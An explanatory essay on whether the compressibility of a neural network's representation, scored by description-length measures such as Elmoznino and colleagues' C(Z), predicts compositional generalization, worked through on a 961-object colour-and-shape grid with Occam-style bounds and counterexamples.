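# Whether the Compressibility of a Representation Predicts Compositional Generalization

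## What is being claimed when compressibility is said to predict generalization?

Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar parts. A person who knows what "jump twice" and "turn left" mean can follow "jump twice and turn left" the first time they hear it. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on examples, do this unreliably with both language and images. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) uses the jumping example and requires that no combination in the test appear in training, but that every part and every rule of combination appear there. Without the second requirement, a network could fail the test because a word was new to it rather than because it combined familiar words incorrectly.

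One explanation of why a network succeeds or fails at compositional generalization concerns its representation of the input, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. The argument is that if those numbers follow a pattern that can be described briefly, as a small stock of parts and a simple rule for combining them, a new combination should get a sensible representation for the same reason the old ones did. In *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) explicitly hypothesize that representations that score high on their compression-based measure should support better compositional generalization. Their example is an image classifier that was trained on cows and beaches separately and now has to handle a cow on a beach. They did not test the hypothesis in that paper and named doing so as a central goal for later work. Other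 researchers have tested similar claims, but they do not all mean the same thing by "compressible" or "predict".

### A grid of 961 objects

*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) uses objects with two abstract attributes, which can be pictured as colour and shape. Each attribute has 31 values, so there are 961 objects. One network, the sender, receives an object and produces a message of two symbols, each from an alphabet of 31. Another network, the receiver, takes in the message and has to report the colour and the shape. Kharitonov and Baroni hard-coded the sender, so they could choose the language. In the simplest language, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, and each of the 961 possible messages names exactly one object.

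The sender is an encoder, the part of a system that produces the representation, and the receiver is a readout, the part that turns the representation into an output. An image classifier has no messages, but we can pick a layer and call everything up to it the encoder and everything after it the readout. The encoder's outputs form a table, Z, with one row per object. For the grid, Z has 961 rows, each containing two symbols if we treat the messages as the representation, or a hundred numbers if we use the receiver's hidden layer instead.

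Whether an encoder counts as compositional depends partly on how powerful the readout is. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) allows only linear readouts, which score each answer by a weighted sum of the numbers in the row. A readout with enough capacity could memorize a separate answer for every row, and then any encoder that keeps the objects distinct would pass as compositional.

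To test generalization, researchers hold some objects back from training. Kharitonov and Baroni hold back a random fifth, about 192 objects. In this random split, the test items come from the same distribution as the training items. Every colour still appears in training with roughly 25 of the shapes, and the missing combinations are scattered across the grid. A compositional split withholds combinations by a rule. For example, the rule might be that 14 of the colours never appear with 14 of the shapes. That removes 196 objects, nearly the same number, and each affected colour still appears with 17 shapes. But a whole block of the grid is missing, and the training data contain a regularity (these colours do not go with those shapes) that a network may learn and rely on.

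When each cell of the grid is a single object, even a random split tests new combinations. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) divides its inputs 90 to 10 and gives the example of training on blue triangles and red circles, with blue circles appearing only at test. But if there are a thousand photographs of each object, a random split over photographs puts red squares in both training and test, so it no longer tests new combinations. The random split in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) is an intermediate case. It withholds complete combinations from a space of 5,400 combinations of several attributes, but a given pair of values can still occur in training with other values of the remaining attributes. A separate split removes a chosen pair of values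 from training altogether.

The choice of test split can change how well a model appears to generalize. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) includes results for a β-VAE, a network trained with a method meant to give each attribute its own part of the representation. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, a classifier using that representation identified shape with 82.35 per cent accuracy on a random test set. On withheld combinations of shape and size, its score was zero after correction for chance. On MPI3D, another image set, the corresponding figures were 90.53 and 89.00. A good score on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on a compositional split, and the size of the drop is hard to predict.

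### Short descriptions

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed code. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares sequences of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line program can print 0001 repeated 2,500 times, but the shortest program for a sequence of coin tosses will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence, because the program has to include the sequence in full.

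Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. No general procedure can find that program, so in practice we can only bound K from above, using the best compression found so far. K also depends on the programming language. Between general-purpose languages, it differs by at most a constant that does not grow with the object. This constant matters much less for long sequences than for small tables.

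Specifying one of 31 symbols takes just under five bits. If the grid's 961 names are unrelated, the only way to record the language is to list them in order, which takes 1,922 symbols, or about 9,500 bits. If the language works word by word, a dictionary of 31 colour words and 31 shape words is enough. That takes 62 symbols, or about 310 bits, plus a line to say that colour comes before shape. Adding a third attribute with 31 values expands the list to 29,791 names of three symbols each, while the dictionary grows to 93 words.

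*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) generalizes this comparison. Among one-to-one mappings of this kind, those that treat each attribute separately have a much lower upper bound on K than a typical mapping. A counting argument shows that most mappings cannot be compressed far below the length of the list. Mappings that share some rules but not all fall in between.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, because a set of names can look scrambled and still follow a formula. In Kharitonov and Baroni's other language, an entangled code, recovering either attribute requires both symbols, yet a line of arithmetic generates all 961 messages. A language can therefore have a short description without working like a word-by-word dictionary.

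A compressible representation has to express a lot and still have a brief description. If the sender produced the same message for every object, the table would be about as short as possible, but useless. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore define their formal score as a ratio rather than a length.

### Four things that can be short

Much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between different objects of compression. All of them have a counterpart on the grid.

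| What one writes down | A short case | A long case |
|---|---|---|
| The task: the correct output for every object | Report the colour and the shape | Report a price drawn at random for each object |
| The training data: the objects shown, with their answers | Each colour appears with one shape only, paired in order | A random scatter of objects, some with wrong answers |
| The representation: the encoder's output for every object | One word per colour, one word per shape | 961 unrelated names |
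| The weights: the numbers that define the network | Weights that a short program generates | Weights with no pattern |

The question only arises if the task itself has a short description. If every object has a random price, the 769 objects in training give no information about the prices of the other 192, and no representation can help.

Training data with a short description can harm generalization. In a training set of 31 objects where each colour appears with only one shape, the colour determines the shape. This makes the description very compact, but it leaves a learner no way to tell colour from shape. Compression of data is also a research subject in its own right. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) measures how much new structure appears when the parts of a string or an image are described together instead of separately. This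 is a property of the string or image and does not depend on how a network later represents it.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents a theorem that, for one class of networks, the smallest total weight size needed to output a given string grows in proportion to K divided by its logarithm. This ties small weights to simple outputs, but training may not find the smallest weights. Weights with a short description also do not guarantee a useful representation. An untrained network gets its weights from a random-number generator, so a short program and a starting number reproduce them exactly. When Uselis and colleagues included an untrained network in a comparison of image encoders, it scored low on both their measure of structure and accuracy for unseen combinations. One could still describe its representation as "run this network on these inputs", but not in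 terms of parts and a rule.

The question here concerns the representation. It matters to interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, because they can inspect a representation but cannot test every combination. Exhaustive testing is trivial on the grid, but ten attributes of 31 values each give about 820 trillion combinations. A word-by-word dictionary for them would have 310 entries. If finding such a dictionary inside a network reliably indicated correct behaviour, researchers could check those 310 entries instead of testing every combination. Uselis and colleagues suggest using their own measure in a similar way, as a diagnostic that works directly on representations.

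### How strong a claim?

"Predicts" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The claim can mean that a compressible representation is sufficient for a network to generalize. One clear counterexample would refute this. Suppose an encoder gives all 961 objects their proper word-by-word names, including the withheld block, but the readout has memorized the training messages and answers wrongly on the rest. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that recent work has found compositional representations insufficient because of memorization and shortcuts. Anyone who defends sufficiency therefore has to add some condition on the readout.

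The claim can also mean that compressibility is necessary, so that networks without it never generalize. Uselis and colleagues prove a result of this form for attributes with two values each. They assume a linear readout trained in the standard way, and they require its predictions to be correct and to stay the same for every permitted training set. Under those conditions, each representation must be a sum of vectors, one for each of its attribute values, and changes in different attributes must move it in directions at right angles to each other. The proof does not cover the grid, but if the same result held there, 62 vectors would account for all 961 rows.

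Chaabouni and colleagues, working with languages that networks developed for themselves, conclude that compositionality is *not* necessary for generalization. The results look contradictory but are about different layers. Chaabouni and colleagues scored the messages, which a recurrent network then processed before a final linear step. In Uselis and colleagues' scheme that recurrent network would count as part of the encoder, so their theorem would constrain its last hidden layer and leave the messages free to be as tangled as they like. (The measures differ as well. Neither paper computes a description length.)

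A weaker, statistical reading is that models with more compressible representations tend to generalize better. Elmoznino and colleagues propose to test their hypothesis in this form, by scoring many models and correlating the scores with accuracy on new combinations. Sufficiency does not imply such a correlation. Chaabouni and colleagues report no general correlation between their measures and accuracy, yet in the same paper they describe the strictest form of compositionality as sufficient. Both can be true if highly compositional languages nearly always generalize and many of the others do too. A correlation can also have an outside cause, since broad training data might separately produce compressible representations and good generalization.

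The remaining reading is causal: making a network's representations more compressible will improve its generalization. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) score how consistently a model's internal states combine according to the rules of the language. They ask separately whether this score predicts accuracy on new combinations and whether training the model to improve the score raises that accuracy. Evidence that the score predicts accuracy would not show that such training works, because a training penalty might make the representation more consistent without changing how the readout uses it. Someone designing a training method needs the causal claim, but the correlation is enough for an interpretability researcher who only wants a warning of likely failure, as long as it holds for the kind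 of network being inspected.

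## How is the compressibility of a representation scored?

To turn "a small stock of parts and a simple rule" into a number, we have to decide which bits count as parts, which as the rule and which as leftover detail. *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality*, by Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025), is the conference version of the 2024 paper that proposed the compression-based measure. It fixes the form of a program that prints the whole table Z, counts the bits in each component and takes a ratio. Most published evidence on generalization uses older scores that don't count bits, and some of these fall when the ratio rises.

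### A program that prints the table

Suppose Z holds the activity of one layer of an image classifier, with one row of numbers per image. For each row, the program stores a short sequence of symbols, which Elmoznino and colleagues call a sentence. It also stores a function that turns sentences into rows. For pictures of scenes, a sentence might list the objects and the relations between them. The symbols are whichever ones make the whole program shortest, rather than words from a human language or symbols picked by a researcher.

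The program has four components, each with a cost in bits:

- The language, p_w, is a probability distribution over sentences. Its cost, K(p_w), is low if each symbol is independent of its neighbours and higher if one symbol constrains the next.
- The sentences, W, cost K(W|p_w), where the bar means "given". Once the program contains p_w, it can store a sentence w in −log2 p_w(w) bits, so common sentences are cheap and rare ones are expensive.
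- The semantics function, f, turns a sentence into a row and costs K(f).
- The corrections cost K(Z|W,f). Discrete symbols seldom reproduce a row of decimals exactly, so f outputs a mean and a spread, and the program stores whatever is needed to get from there to the true row. A worse guess needs more bits. (One has to round the rows first, because an exact real number would take infinitely many bits.)

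The total is

K(Z) = K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W,f)

where p_w, W and f are the combination that makes the sum smallest. A more elaborate f is worth having only if it saves more bits elsewhere than it costs.

This assumes that the shortest program for Z has this form. If it doesn't, the sum overstates K(Z). Elmoznino and colleagues accept this because they want representations without symbol-like structure to score badly. Smooth representations also score badly. A layer that encodes the angle of a rotating object along a continuous curve might have a short description in terms of one real number, but a finite set of symbols can only approximate the curve, and correcting the errors takes many bits. Elmoznino and colleagues mention that a continuous version of the definition may be possible, but they work only with discrete parts.

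### Why the score is a ratio

Representational compositionality is the total divided by what remains to be paid once the sentences are known:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

The denominator is the number of bits needed to describe the semantics function and the corrections. C(Z) therefore equals one plus the ratio of the bits that describe the parts to the bits in the denominator. It is high when most of the information in Z is about which parts occur where, and little is about how to interpret them.

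If the score used only the denominator, a constant representation would score best. The best program for identical rows has one word and a function that always outputs the same row. This program uses few bits for the function but also few for the sentences, so C(Z) is low. The numerator therefore raises the score of representations that can express many different things. Elmoznino and colleagues connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that languages become compositional under competing pressures to be expressive and compact.

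Sometimes the parts come from outside, for example as captions, as messages between two networks or as the known attributes of a dataset. For this case they define language-system compositionality:

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L)

Here W^L is the supplied set of sentences, and the denominator is again the description length of the semantics function and the corrections. C^L is much easier to estimate because it doesn't require searching for the best sentences. But it scores the representation only relative to the supplied sentences, so a low C^L may mean only that they are the wrong parts for this representation.

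### Bit counts on the grid

For a language, Z holds what the messages stand for. On the grid of 961 objects, W^L is the list of messages and Z is the list of colour and shape pairs.

Identifying one of 961 objects takes log2 961, or about 9.91 bits, so identifying the object in every row takes 961 × log2 961, or about 9,522 bits. This total is K(Z) under the formula that Elmoznino and colleagues use for games of this kind. The formula treats the objects as random draws. If they came in a fixed order, a line of code could print them all and K(Z) would be tiny.

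Now suppose the program is also given the messages. If the language works word by word, f is a dictionary of 62 entries, which takes 62 × log2 31, or about 307 bits. Its output needs no correction, so C^L is 9,522 divided by 307, or about 31. If the 961 names are unrelated, f has to list the object for each message separately. That takes the full 9,522 bits, so C^L is 1.

Languages in between get intermediate scores, but the score falls quickly as irregular names are added. Suppose the word-by-word language has 50 irregular names, about 5 per cent of the total. The program has to store the message and the object for each exception, which takes roughly 20 bits. That adds about 990 bits to the dictionary, and C^L drops from 31 to about 7.

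These counts ignore the program's fixed overhead, such as the code that looks up a word and puts the colour before the shape. The overhead hardly matters for the full table, but it can matter a lot for the dictionary, where 300 bits would halve the score.

The score for a perfect dictionary also depends on the size of the grid. Adding a third attribute of 31 values raises it from 31 to 961. In the game that Elmoznino and colleagues used, which has two attributes of eight values each, it is 8. A score of 8 can therefore be perfect on one grid and mediocre on another, although a score of 1 always means that the messages are no improvement on a full list.

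### Estimating description length with a learner

On real data nobody hands us the dictionary, so K(Z|W^L) has to come from a compression method. Elmoznino and colleagues use prequential coding, which turns a learning algorithm into a compressor. On the grid it would work like this:

1. Put the 961 pairs of message and object in a random order.
2. Record the first object in full, at a cost of 9.91 bits.
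3. Train a network on the first pair. Show it the second message and let it assign a probability to every possible object. Record the second object at a cost of −log2 of the probability that the network gave to the right answer.
4. Train on the first two pairs, predict the third object, and continue to the end of the list.
5. Add up the costs.

If the network gives the right object a probability of one half, recording it costs one bit. At 99 per cent it costs about 0.015 bits. A confident wrong answer is expensive. The sum is the prequential code length:

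L = Σ −log2 p_i(z_{i+1} | w_{i+1}), for i from 0 to N − 1

where p_i is the network after training on the first i pairs. The program never has to store the network's weights, because anyone with the same learning algorithm can repeat the training on the pairs decoded so far.

If we plot the number of bits needed to encode each object against the number of pairs already seen, the code length is the area under the curve. For unrelated names, a sensible learner stays at about 9.9 bits per object, so the curve is flat and the area is the 9,522 bits of the full table. For the word-by-word language, the curve falls. After 100 random objects, about 60 of the 62 words have occurred at least once, so a learner with the rule built in that the first symbol gives the colour and the second the shape would need almost no more bits. Its total would be close to the 307 bits of the dictionary. A real network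 has to learn that rule from examples, so it needs more bits and the estimated C^L comes out below 31.

The curve's final height is the code length per object after learning. The area below that height estimates K(Z|W,f), and the area between that height and the curve estimates K(f). The sum of the two areas is an upper bound on the true code length.

Each step is also a small generalization test, since the network predicts an item before training on it. On the grid, a short prequential code means that the learner did well on a series of random splits with more and more training data, so it would be unsurprising if the score correlated with accuracy on a random split. The score is much weaker evidence of how well the learner generalizes when a rule removes a whole block of the grid from the training data.

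In practice, Elmoznino and colleagues took some shortcuts. They used a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units, added data in chunks of 50 pairs instead of retraining after each pair, and set aside 400 pairs to decide when to stop training. Their data contained 50 messages for each of 64 objects, so many of the later predictions were about objects the learner had already seen, which are easier than predictions about new combinations.

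### What has a real score so far

Using this method, Elmoznino and colleagues estimated C^L for languages developed in a game by trained agents, with and without repeated resets of the agents, and for five natural languages. For the natural languages, they took 414,010 English image captions and used a translation model to produce French, Spanish, German and Japanese versions. They used vectors from a multilingual sentence model to represent the meanings. They assumed that K(Z) was equal for all five languages rather than estimating it, so they could obtain only relative scores. The scores were nearly equal, with Japanese slightly ahead. This is weak evidence about the languages themselves, because four of the five sets of sentences came from one translation model and all the meanings came from another model.

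They hypothesize that a high C(Z) helps generalization, but they have calculated C(Z) only for artificial data, not for any trained network. Estimating it for a trained network would require finding both the sentences and the semantics function f. They sketch a method in which one network compresses each row of Z into a sentence, another reconstructs the row, and a third learns which sentences are common. Prequential coding would then give the description lengths of the language and of f. They warn that such systems are often unstable in training, and that the result could depend on the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data.

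Estimation remains a problem. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino and colleagues define a different quantity, K(m_x | m_a, m_b), the number of bits needed to describe the best model of a whole given the best models of its two parts. This score barely rises when more data with the same pattern is added or when two unrelated objects are placed side by side. They estimated it with a grammar-based compressor for strings and with small neural networks for images. They say their experiments do not show how stable the scores are across compressors.

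### Comparing distances instead of counting bits

Topographic similarity is the most common substitute for a description length in research on emergent languages. For every pair of objects, Chaabouni and colleagues count the attributes on which the objects differ and the single-symbol edits needed to turn one object's message into the other's. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the two counts. On the grid, the word-by-word language scores exactly 1, because changing one attribute always changes one symbol.

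Topographic similarity is connected to description length because simple functions tend to preserve distances. If f copies its input or applies a linear map, similar sentences get similar representations. But the correlation does not measure the size of the dictionary or how much the messages can express, and it depends on the choice of distance. Chaabouni and colleagues point out that a language that joins symbols in a fixed order can have the same topographic similarity as one that inserts and deletes symbols in no fixed order.

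Elmoznino and colleagues compared C(Z) with this measure, which they call topological similarity, on artificial representations. Because they had written the programs that generated Z, they could calculate the description length of each component directly. In the simplest design, a sentence has 16 words from a vocabulary of ten. A lookup table maps each word to four numbers, which are joined into a row of 64 numbers with a little noise added. They generated 1,000 rows at a time and varied one property while holding the others fixed.

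Another set of experiments used sentences from an artificial grammar. Each grammar rule had its own matrix for combining the vectors of two neighbouring phrases, and the program applied the rules up the parse tree until one vector remained.

| What varied | C(Z) | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sentences, same length of row | Rises | Falls |
| Larger vocabulary | Rises sharply, then falls | Falls |
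| More numbers per word | Falls | Rises |
| Longer groups of words sharing one table entry | Falls | Falls |
| More grammar rules at each level | Falls | Follows loosely, with much noise |
| More grammar levels with rules of their own | Falls | Follows loosely, with much noise |

The clearest disagreements concern sentence length and how many numbers there are per word. Longer sentences allow more combinations, and each word accounts for a smaller piece of the row, so the table shrinks while the sentences carry more information. More numbers per word make the table larger without allowing new combinations. The extra bits appear in both the numerator and the denominator of C(Z), which pulls the ratio towards 1. This would make trained networks harder to compare, because a wider layer could get a lower score even if its parts combined in the same way.

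Both measures fall when groups of words share an entry, as in an idiom like "break a leg". The table grows from 40 numbers for single words to 800 for pairs and 160,000 for groups of four. For groups of four, the calculated C(Z) is no longer exact, because the table has 10,000 entries but 1,000 sentences contain only 4,000 groups. A program that left out the unused entries could be shorter. Both measures would still fall after this correction, since even 4,000 entries take far more space to describe than ten.

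These experiments all tested whether a score agreed with intuitions about what is compositional. No network had to perform a task with the representations, so the experiments support C(Z) as a definition but do not test whether it predicts generalization.

### Symbols that stand for one attribute

Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two more specific scores. Positional disentanglement measures how far each position in a message informs about one attribute only:

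posdis = (1/c) Σ_j [I(s_j; a_1) − I(s_j; a_2)] / H(s_j)

Here c is the length of the message and s_j is the symbol in position j. The mutual information I(s_j; a) is the number of bits that the symbol gives about attribute a. For each position, a_1 is the attribute with the highest mutual information and a_2 is the attribute with the second highest. Dividing by the entropy H(s_j), which measures how much the symbol varies, keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the word-by-word language, the first symbol gives 4.95 bits about colour and none about shape, and its entropy is 4.95 bits. The same holds for the second symbol with colour and shape swapped, so the language scores 1.

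Bag-of-symbols disentanglement is for languages where order doesn't matter, as in "cats and dogs". The formula is the same except that n_j, the number of times symbol j occurs in the message, replaces s_j, and the average runs over the vocabulary instead of the positions. On the grid, this can reverse the result. If the same 31 symbols name colours in first position and shapes in second, a symbol's count carries as much information about one attribute as about the other, and the score is 0. If colours and shapes have separate symbols, the score is 1. The dictionary takes about 307 bits in both cases.

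A language that does well on either score has a dictionary with one entry per value, and so a short description. But a language with a short description can still score poorly, because the formulas don't measure regularities that only appear across two symbols. The scores also agree poorly with one another. Across all the languages from successful training runs, Chaabouni and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.08 between topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, 0.38 between topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, and 0.31 between the two disentanglement scores. A generalization result based on one score may not hold for the others, let alone for C^L.

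### Rebuilding the representation from its parts

*Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) takes an approach closer to the semantics function. It requires a known tree for each input, showing the input's parts and how they are grouped. The researcher chooses a distance and a rule for combining vectors, such as addition. An optimizer then adjusts one vector per part so that combining the vectors along each tree gives a result as close as possible to the network's representation of that input. Tree reconstruction error is the average remaining distance, and zero is a perfect score.

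As a check, Andreas applied the score to the vectors of two-word phrases and compared it with human ratings. Phrases that people rated as more compositional tended to have lower error, with a correlation of −0.34. "Polo shirt" was among the phrases with the lowest error, and "nest egg" was among those with the highest.

The error corresponds to the corrections, K(Z|W,f), but is measured in distance instead of bits. The score does not include K(f), the description length of the combining rule. Andreas shows that if every input has its own tree and the optimizer may choose any combining rule, the error can always be zero, because the rule can simply return the network's representation for each tree. For the grid, such a rule would be the full 9,522-bit table, and C^L would be 1. Andreas therefore fixes the rule in advance as addition for vectors and restricts it for messages to a pair of matrices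 that can move symbols to other positions but cannot change which symbols occur. This keeps the score from being trivial, but a high error may then reflect a poor choice of rule.

Tree reconstruction error also has no counterpart to the numerator of C(Z). In Andreas's communication game, many of the languages with low error were trivial, such as one in which the speaker sent the same message whatever it saw. In an experiment with images, the error was low at the start of training, when the representations contained little information about the input, then rose before falling.

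If no input has an error above ε, then under mild conditions on the distance and the rule, two representations can be at most 2ε further apart than their trees. But two very different trees can still share a representation, so low error does not guarantee high topographic similarity.

The grid allows the scores to be compared on the same languages. One entangled code numbers the colours and the shapes from 0 to 30. Its first symbol is the colour plus the shape, and its second is the colour plus twice the shape, starting again from 0 after 30. Subtracting the first symbol from the second gives the shape, and subtracting the shape from the first symbol gives the colour.

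| Language | C^L | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Tree reconstruction error, using addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word per colour, one per shape | About 31 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Entangled code | High; only the program overhead limits it | About −0.07 | 0 | Large |
| 961 unrelated names | 1 | About 0 | About 0 | Large |
| Same message for every object | 1 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 |

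All three proxies group the entangled code with the unrelated names, even though two subtractions decode it. If a network generalized well with such a code, that would count against the proxies as predictors of generalization, but it would not show that a network can generalize without a compressible representation. A prequential estimate could still give the entangled code a low C^L if the network used for the estimate needed many examples to learn the subtractions.

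## Why would a short description imply correct behaviour on new combinations?

A short rule that reproduces the representations of the objects seen in training also gives a representation for every other combination of the same parts. The network will behave correctly on those combinations only if the rule is right for them and the network follows it. Elmoznino and colleagues hypothesize that this will happen, and argue briefly that a simple semantics function will generalize better to new combinations. It will then assign them a meaningful representation instead of an arbitrary one, which later parts of the network should be able to use. They don't attempt a proof, and think one may be hard to find because their definition is so general that it assumes nothing about the architecture, the training or the format of the representation.

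Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The representation of the seen inputs is a simple function of their parts.
2. Simple functions that fit the seen cases also fit the unseen ones.
3. The encoder assigns unseen inputs the right parts, and so the representation that goes with those parts.
4. The readout treats that representation correctly.

If all four hold, the network gets new combinations right. A compression score such as C(Z) only measures whether the first one holds.

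### Simple tasks and simple parts

In Kharitonov and Baroni's word-by-word language, the messages are a simple function of colour and shape because the researchers wrote them that way. For trained networks, the best argument for expecting such simplicity is that training tends to find simple solutions anyway. Elmoznino and colleagues note that trained representations are often surprisingly simple for networks with so many weights. But they concede that, without additional constraints, these representations do not support compositional generalization, which they take as a sign that the representations lack compositional structure.

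A short description may not support new combinations if the task needs very little information. A network that only has to tell the red square from the other 960 objects can represent each object as a yes or a no. This representation is very short, but it contains no colours or shapes to recombine. Elmoznino and colleagues make a similar point about software. Dividing a single narrow program into reusable functions may make it longer, but the functions save space when many programs share them. They suggest that training a network on many related tasks could similarly make its simplest representation one with reusable parts. Other researchers have reported results consistent with this.

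### What a short rule guarantees

Simple rules provably generalize if the test items come from the same distribution as the training items. *Sharpening Occam's Razor* gives a proof based on Kolmogorov complexity, but a simpler version is enough for the grid.

Consider rules that turn a message into an object. Before looking at any data, we fix a code that writes each rule h in K(h) bits, such that no rule's code is the beginning of another's. For any code of this kind, the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all rules is at most 1. The derivation then goes as follows:

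1. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of the items that the distribution produces. Its chance of getting m independently drawn training items all right is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. Allow each rule a chance of δ × 2^(−K(h)) of fitting the training data by luck. Short rules get a larger allowance than long ones.
3. Set e^(−εm) equal to that allowance and solve for ε. The result is (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.
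4. A rule with a higher error than this has less than its allowance of fitting all m items. The allowances add up to at most δ, so the chance that any such rule fits is at most δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every rule that fits all the training data satisfies

error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With m = 769 independent draws and δ = 0.05, the bound for the 307-bit dictionary is (212.8 + 3.0)/769, or about 28 per cent. For the full table of 9,522 bits, it is over 800 per cent, which is no guarantee. The table might still be correct, but a rule that long could have fitted the training data whatever the true rule was.

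The bound is loose, since the dictionary's true error is zero. It also soon becomes uninformative as descriptions get longer. The language with 50 irregular names needs about 1,300 bits, which already pushes the bound above 100 per cent.

On the grid, the bound can be rewritten in terms of C^L. Recording m random objects takes 9.91m bits. If a rule of K bits decodes all the messages exactly, C^L is therefore 9.91m/K, and the bound is roughly 6.9/C^L. The dictionary scores about 25 on 769 objects, so the bound is again 28 per cent, and the bound guarantees nothing for a language that scores below 7. This links a compression score to generalization mathematically, but only for test items from the training distribution.

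Similar bounds exist for rules that make some mistakes in training. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds a square-root term to the training error, which gives a bound of 37 per cent for the dictionary. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) applies this reasoning to trained networks. The fewer bits a compressed copy of the network takes up, the tighter the bound on its error. The paper compresses the network itself, rather than its representation of the inputs. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the guarantee holds even for a learner that may choose among all possible programs, as long as the program it chooses fits well and has low complexity.

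Networks also seem to learn simple rules without any explicit pressure to do so. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) trained 5,000 small networks until each fitted its training data perfectly, then discarded those that had learned functions above a chosen level of complexity. Removing them typically made little difference to the error, because training rarely produced complex functions.

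### An exception in the withheld corner

The "error" in the bound is an average over the distribution that produced the training data. Even for test items from that distribution, this average can understate the error on objects missing from the training data. If the 769 draws are independent, some objects come up repeatedly and only about 529 of the 961 appear. A rule that fits the training data is right about all of those, so any mistakes fall on the other 432. A rule with an average error of 28 per cent could be wrong on about 62 per cent of them.

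A compositional split makes the problem worse. The withheld combinations had probability zero in training, so they contribute nothing to the average, and a rule can be wrong about every one of them without violating the bound.

Such a rule is easy to construct. We number the colours and shapes from 0 to 30 and withhold from training the 196 objects whose colour and shape are both above 16. The rule uses the dictionary except when both numbers are above 16, in which case it gives the next shape, wrapping from 30 to 17. The test for "above 16" and the shift take perhaps 20 bits in a compact programming language. The table compares this rule with the plain dictionary and with a rule that stores the 765 training objects and gives one fixed answer for everything else. The bounds assume 765 independent draws from the training objects.

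| Rule | Length in bits | Occam bound | Error on the training distribution | Error in the withheld corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 307 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Dictionary with the exception | About 327 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| List of seen objects | About 7,600 | None | 0% | At least 99% |

The bound distinguishes the dictionary from the list, but barely from the rule with the exception. A compression score has the same weakness. If we compute C^L from the training objects alone, the two rules produce identical data and get the same score. If we include the withheld corner, the language with the exception scores about 29 and the regular one about 31. A language can therefore be highly compressible over the whole grid even though a receiver that uses the plain dictionary gets the shape wrong for all 196 new combinations.

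*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves more generally that if the set of candidate rules is finite and every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, then training will eventually reveal whatever the test can check. This can fail if some inputs never appear. In the theorem's example, training covers infinitely many different inputs, but every learner still does badly on some target, however much data it has.

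Real networks can learn such exceptions if trained to. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on pictures of circles that varied in background colour, circle colour and size, with two values for each. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations: one base combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The model then drew the other four accurately.

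To find out what else a network could have learned, they reduced the task to copying three numbers with a two-layer network. When trained on the same four combinations, the network reliably copied the four withheld ones too. They then trained further networks with 400 extra examples that gave wrong answers for the withheld combinations. These networks also fitted the original four, but their weights were consistently larger. This suggests that, in a very small case, ordinary training avoids solutions that get the withheld combinations wrong, even though the network could represent them. The weight comparison is less informative, because learning extra irregular examples would probably require larger weights anyway, and weight size is only a proxy for description length.

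### Is the shortest rule the right one?

A natural reply to the counterexample is that the plain dictionary is still the shortest rule that fits, so a learner that prefers short rules will choose it and be right. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction makes this preference precise by giving each program of length K a weight proportional to 2^(−K). The 20 extra bits reduce the weight of the exception rule by a factor of about a million. (There are many possible exceptions, though, and together they can have far more weight than any single one.)

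This preference has to come from outside the data, since both rules fit every training object. Ge and colleagues assume that the true model is the simplest, by some chosen measure, of all the models that fit the training distribution. If it is simpler than every competitor by a fixed margin, they prove that a learner that penalizes complexity will find it, with an error on the new combinations that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. On the grid, the margin would be the extra complexity of the simplest exception. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* offers some support for the assumption by arguing that real-world data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity. This makes the assumption reasonable for many problems, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular part of a dataset is regular.

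The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the same difficulty with the word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. We prefer "green" because defining "grue" seems to require an extra clause about the date. But for someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", as basic words, defining "green" would require the date. Similarly, a programming language whose basic shape words already shifted in the withheld corner would make the exception rule shorter than the dictionary.

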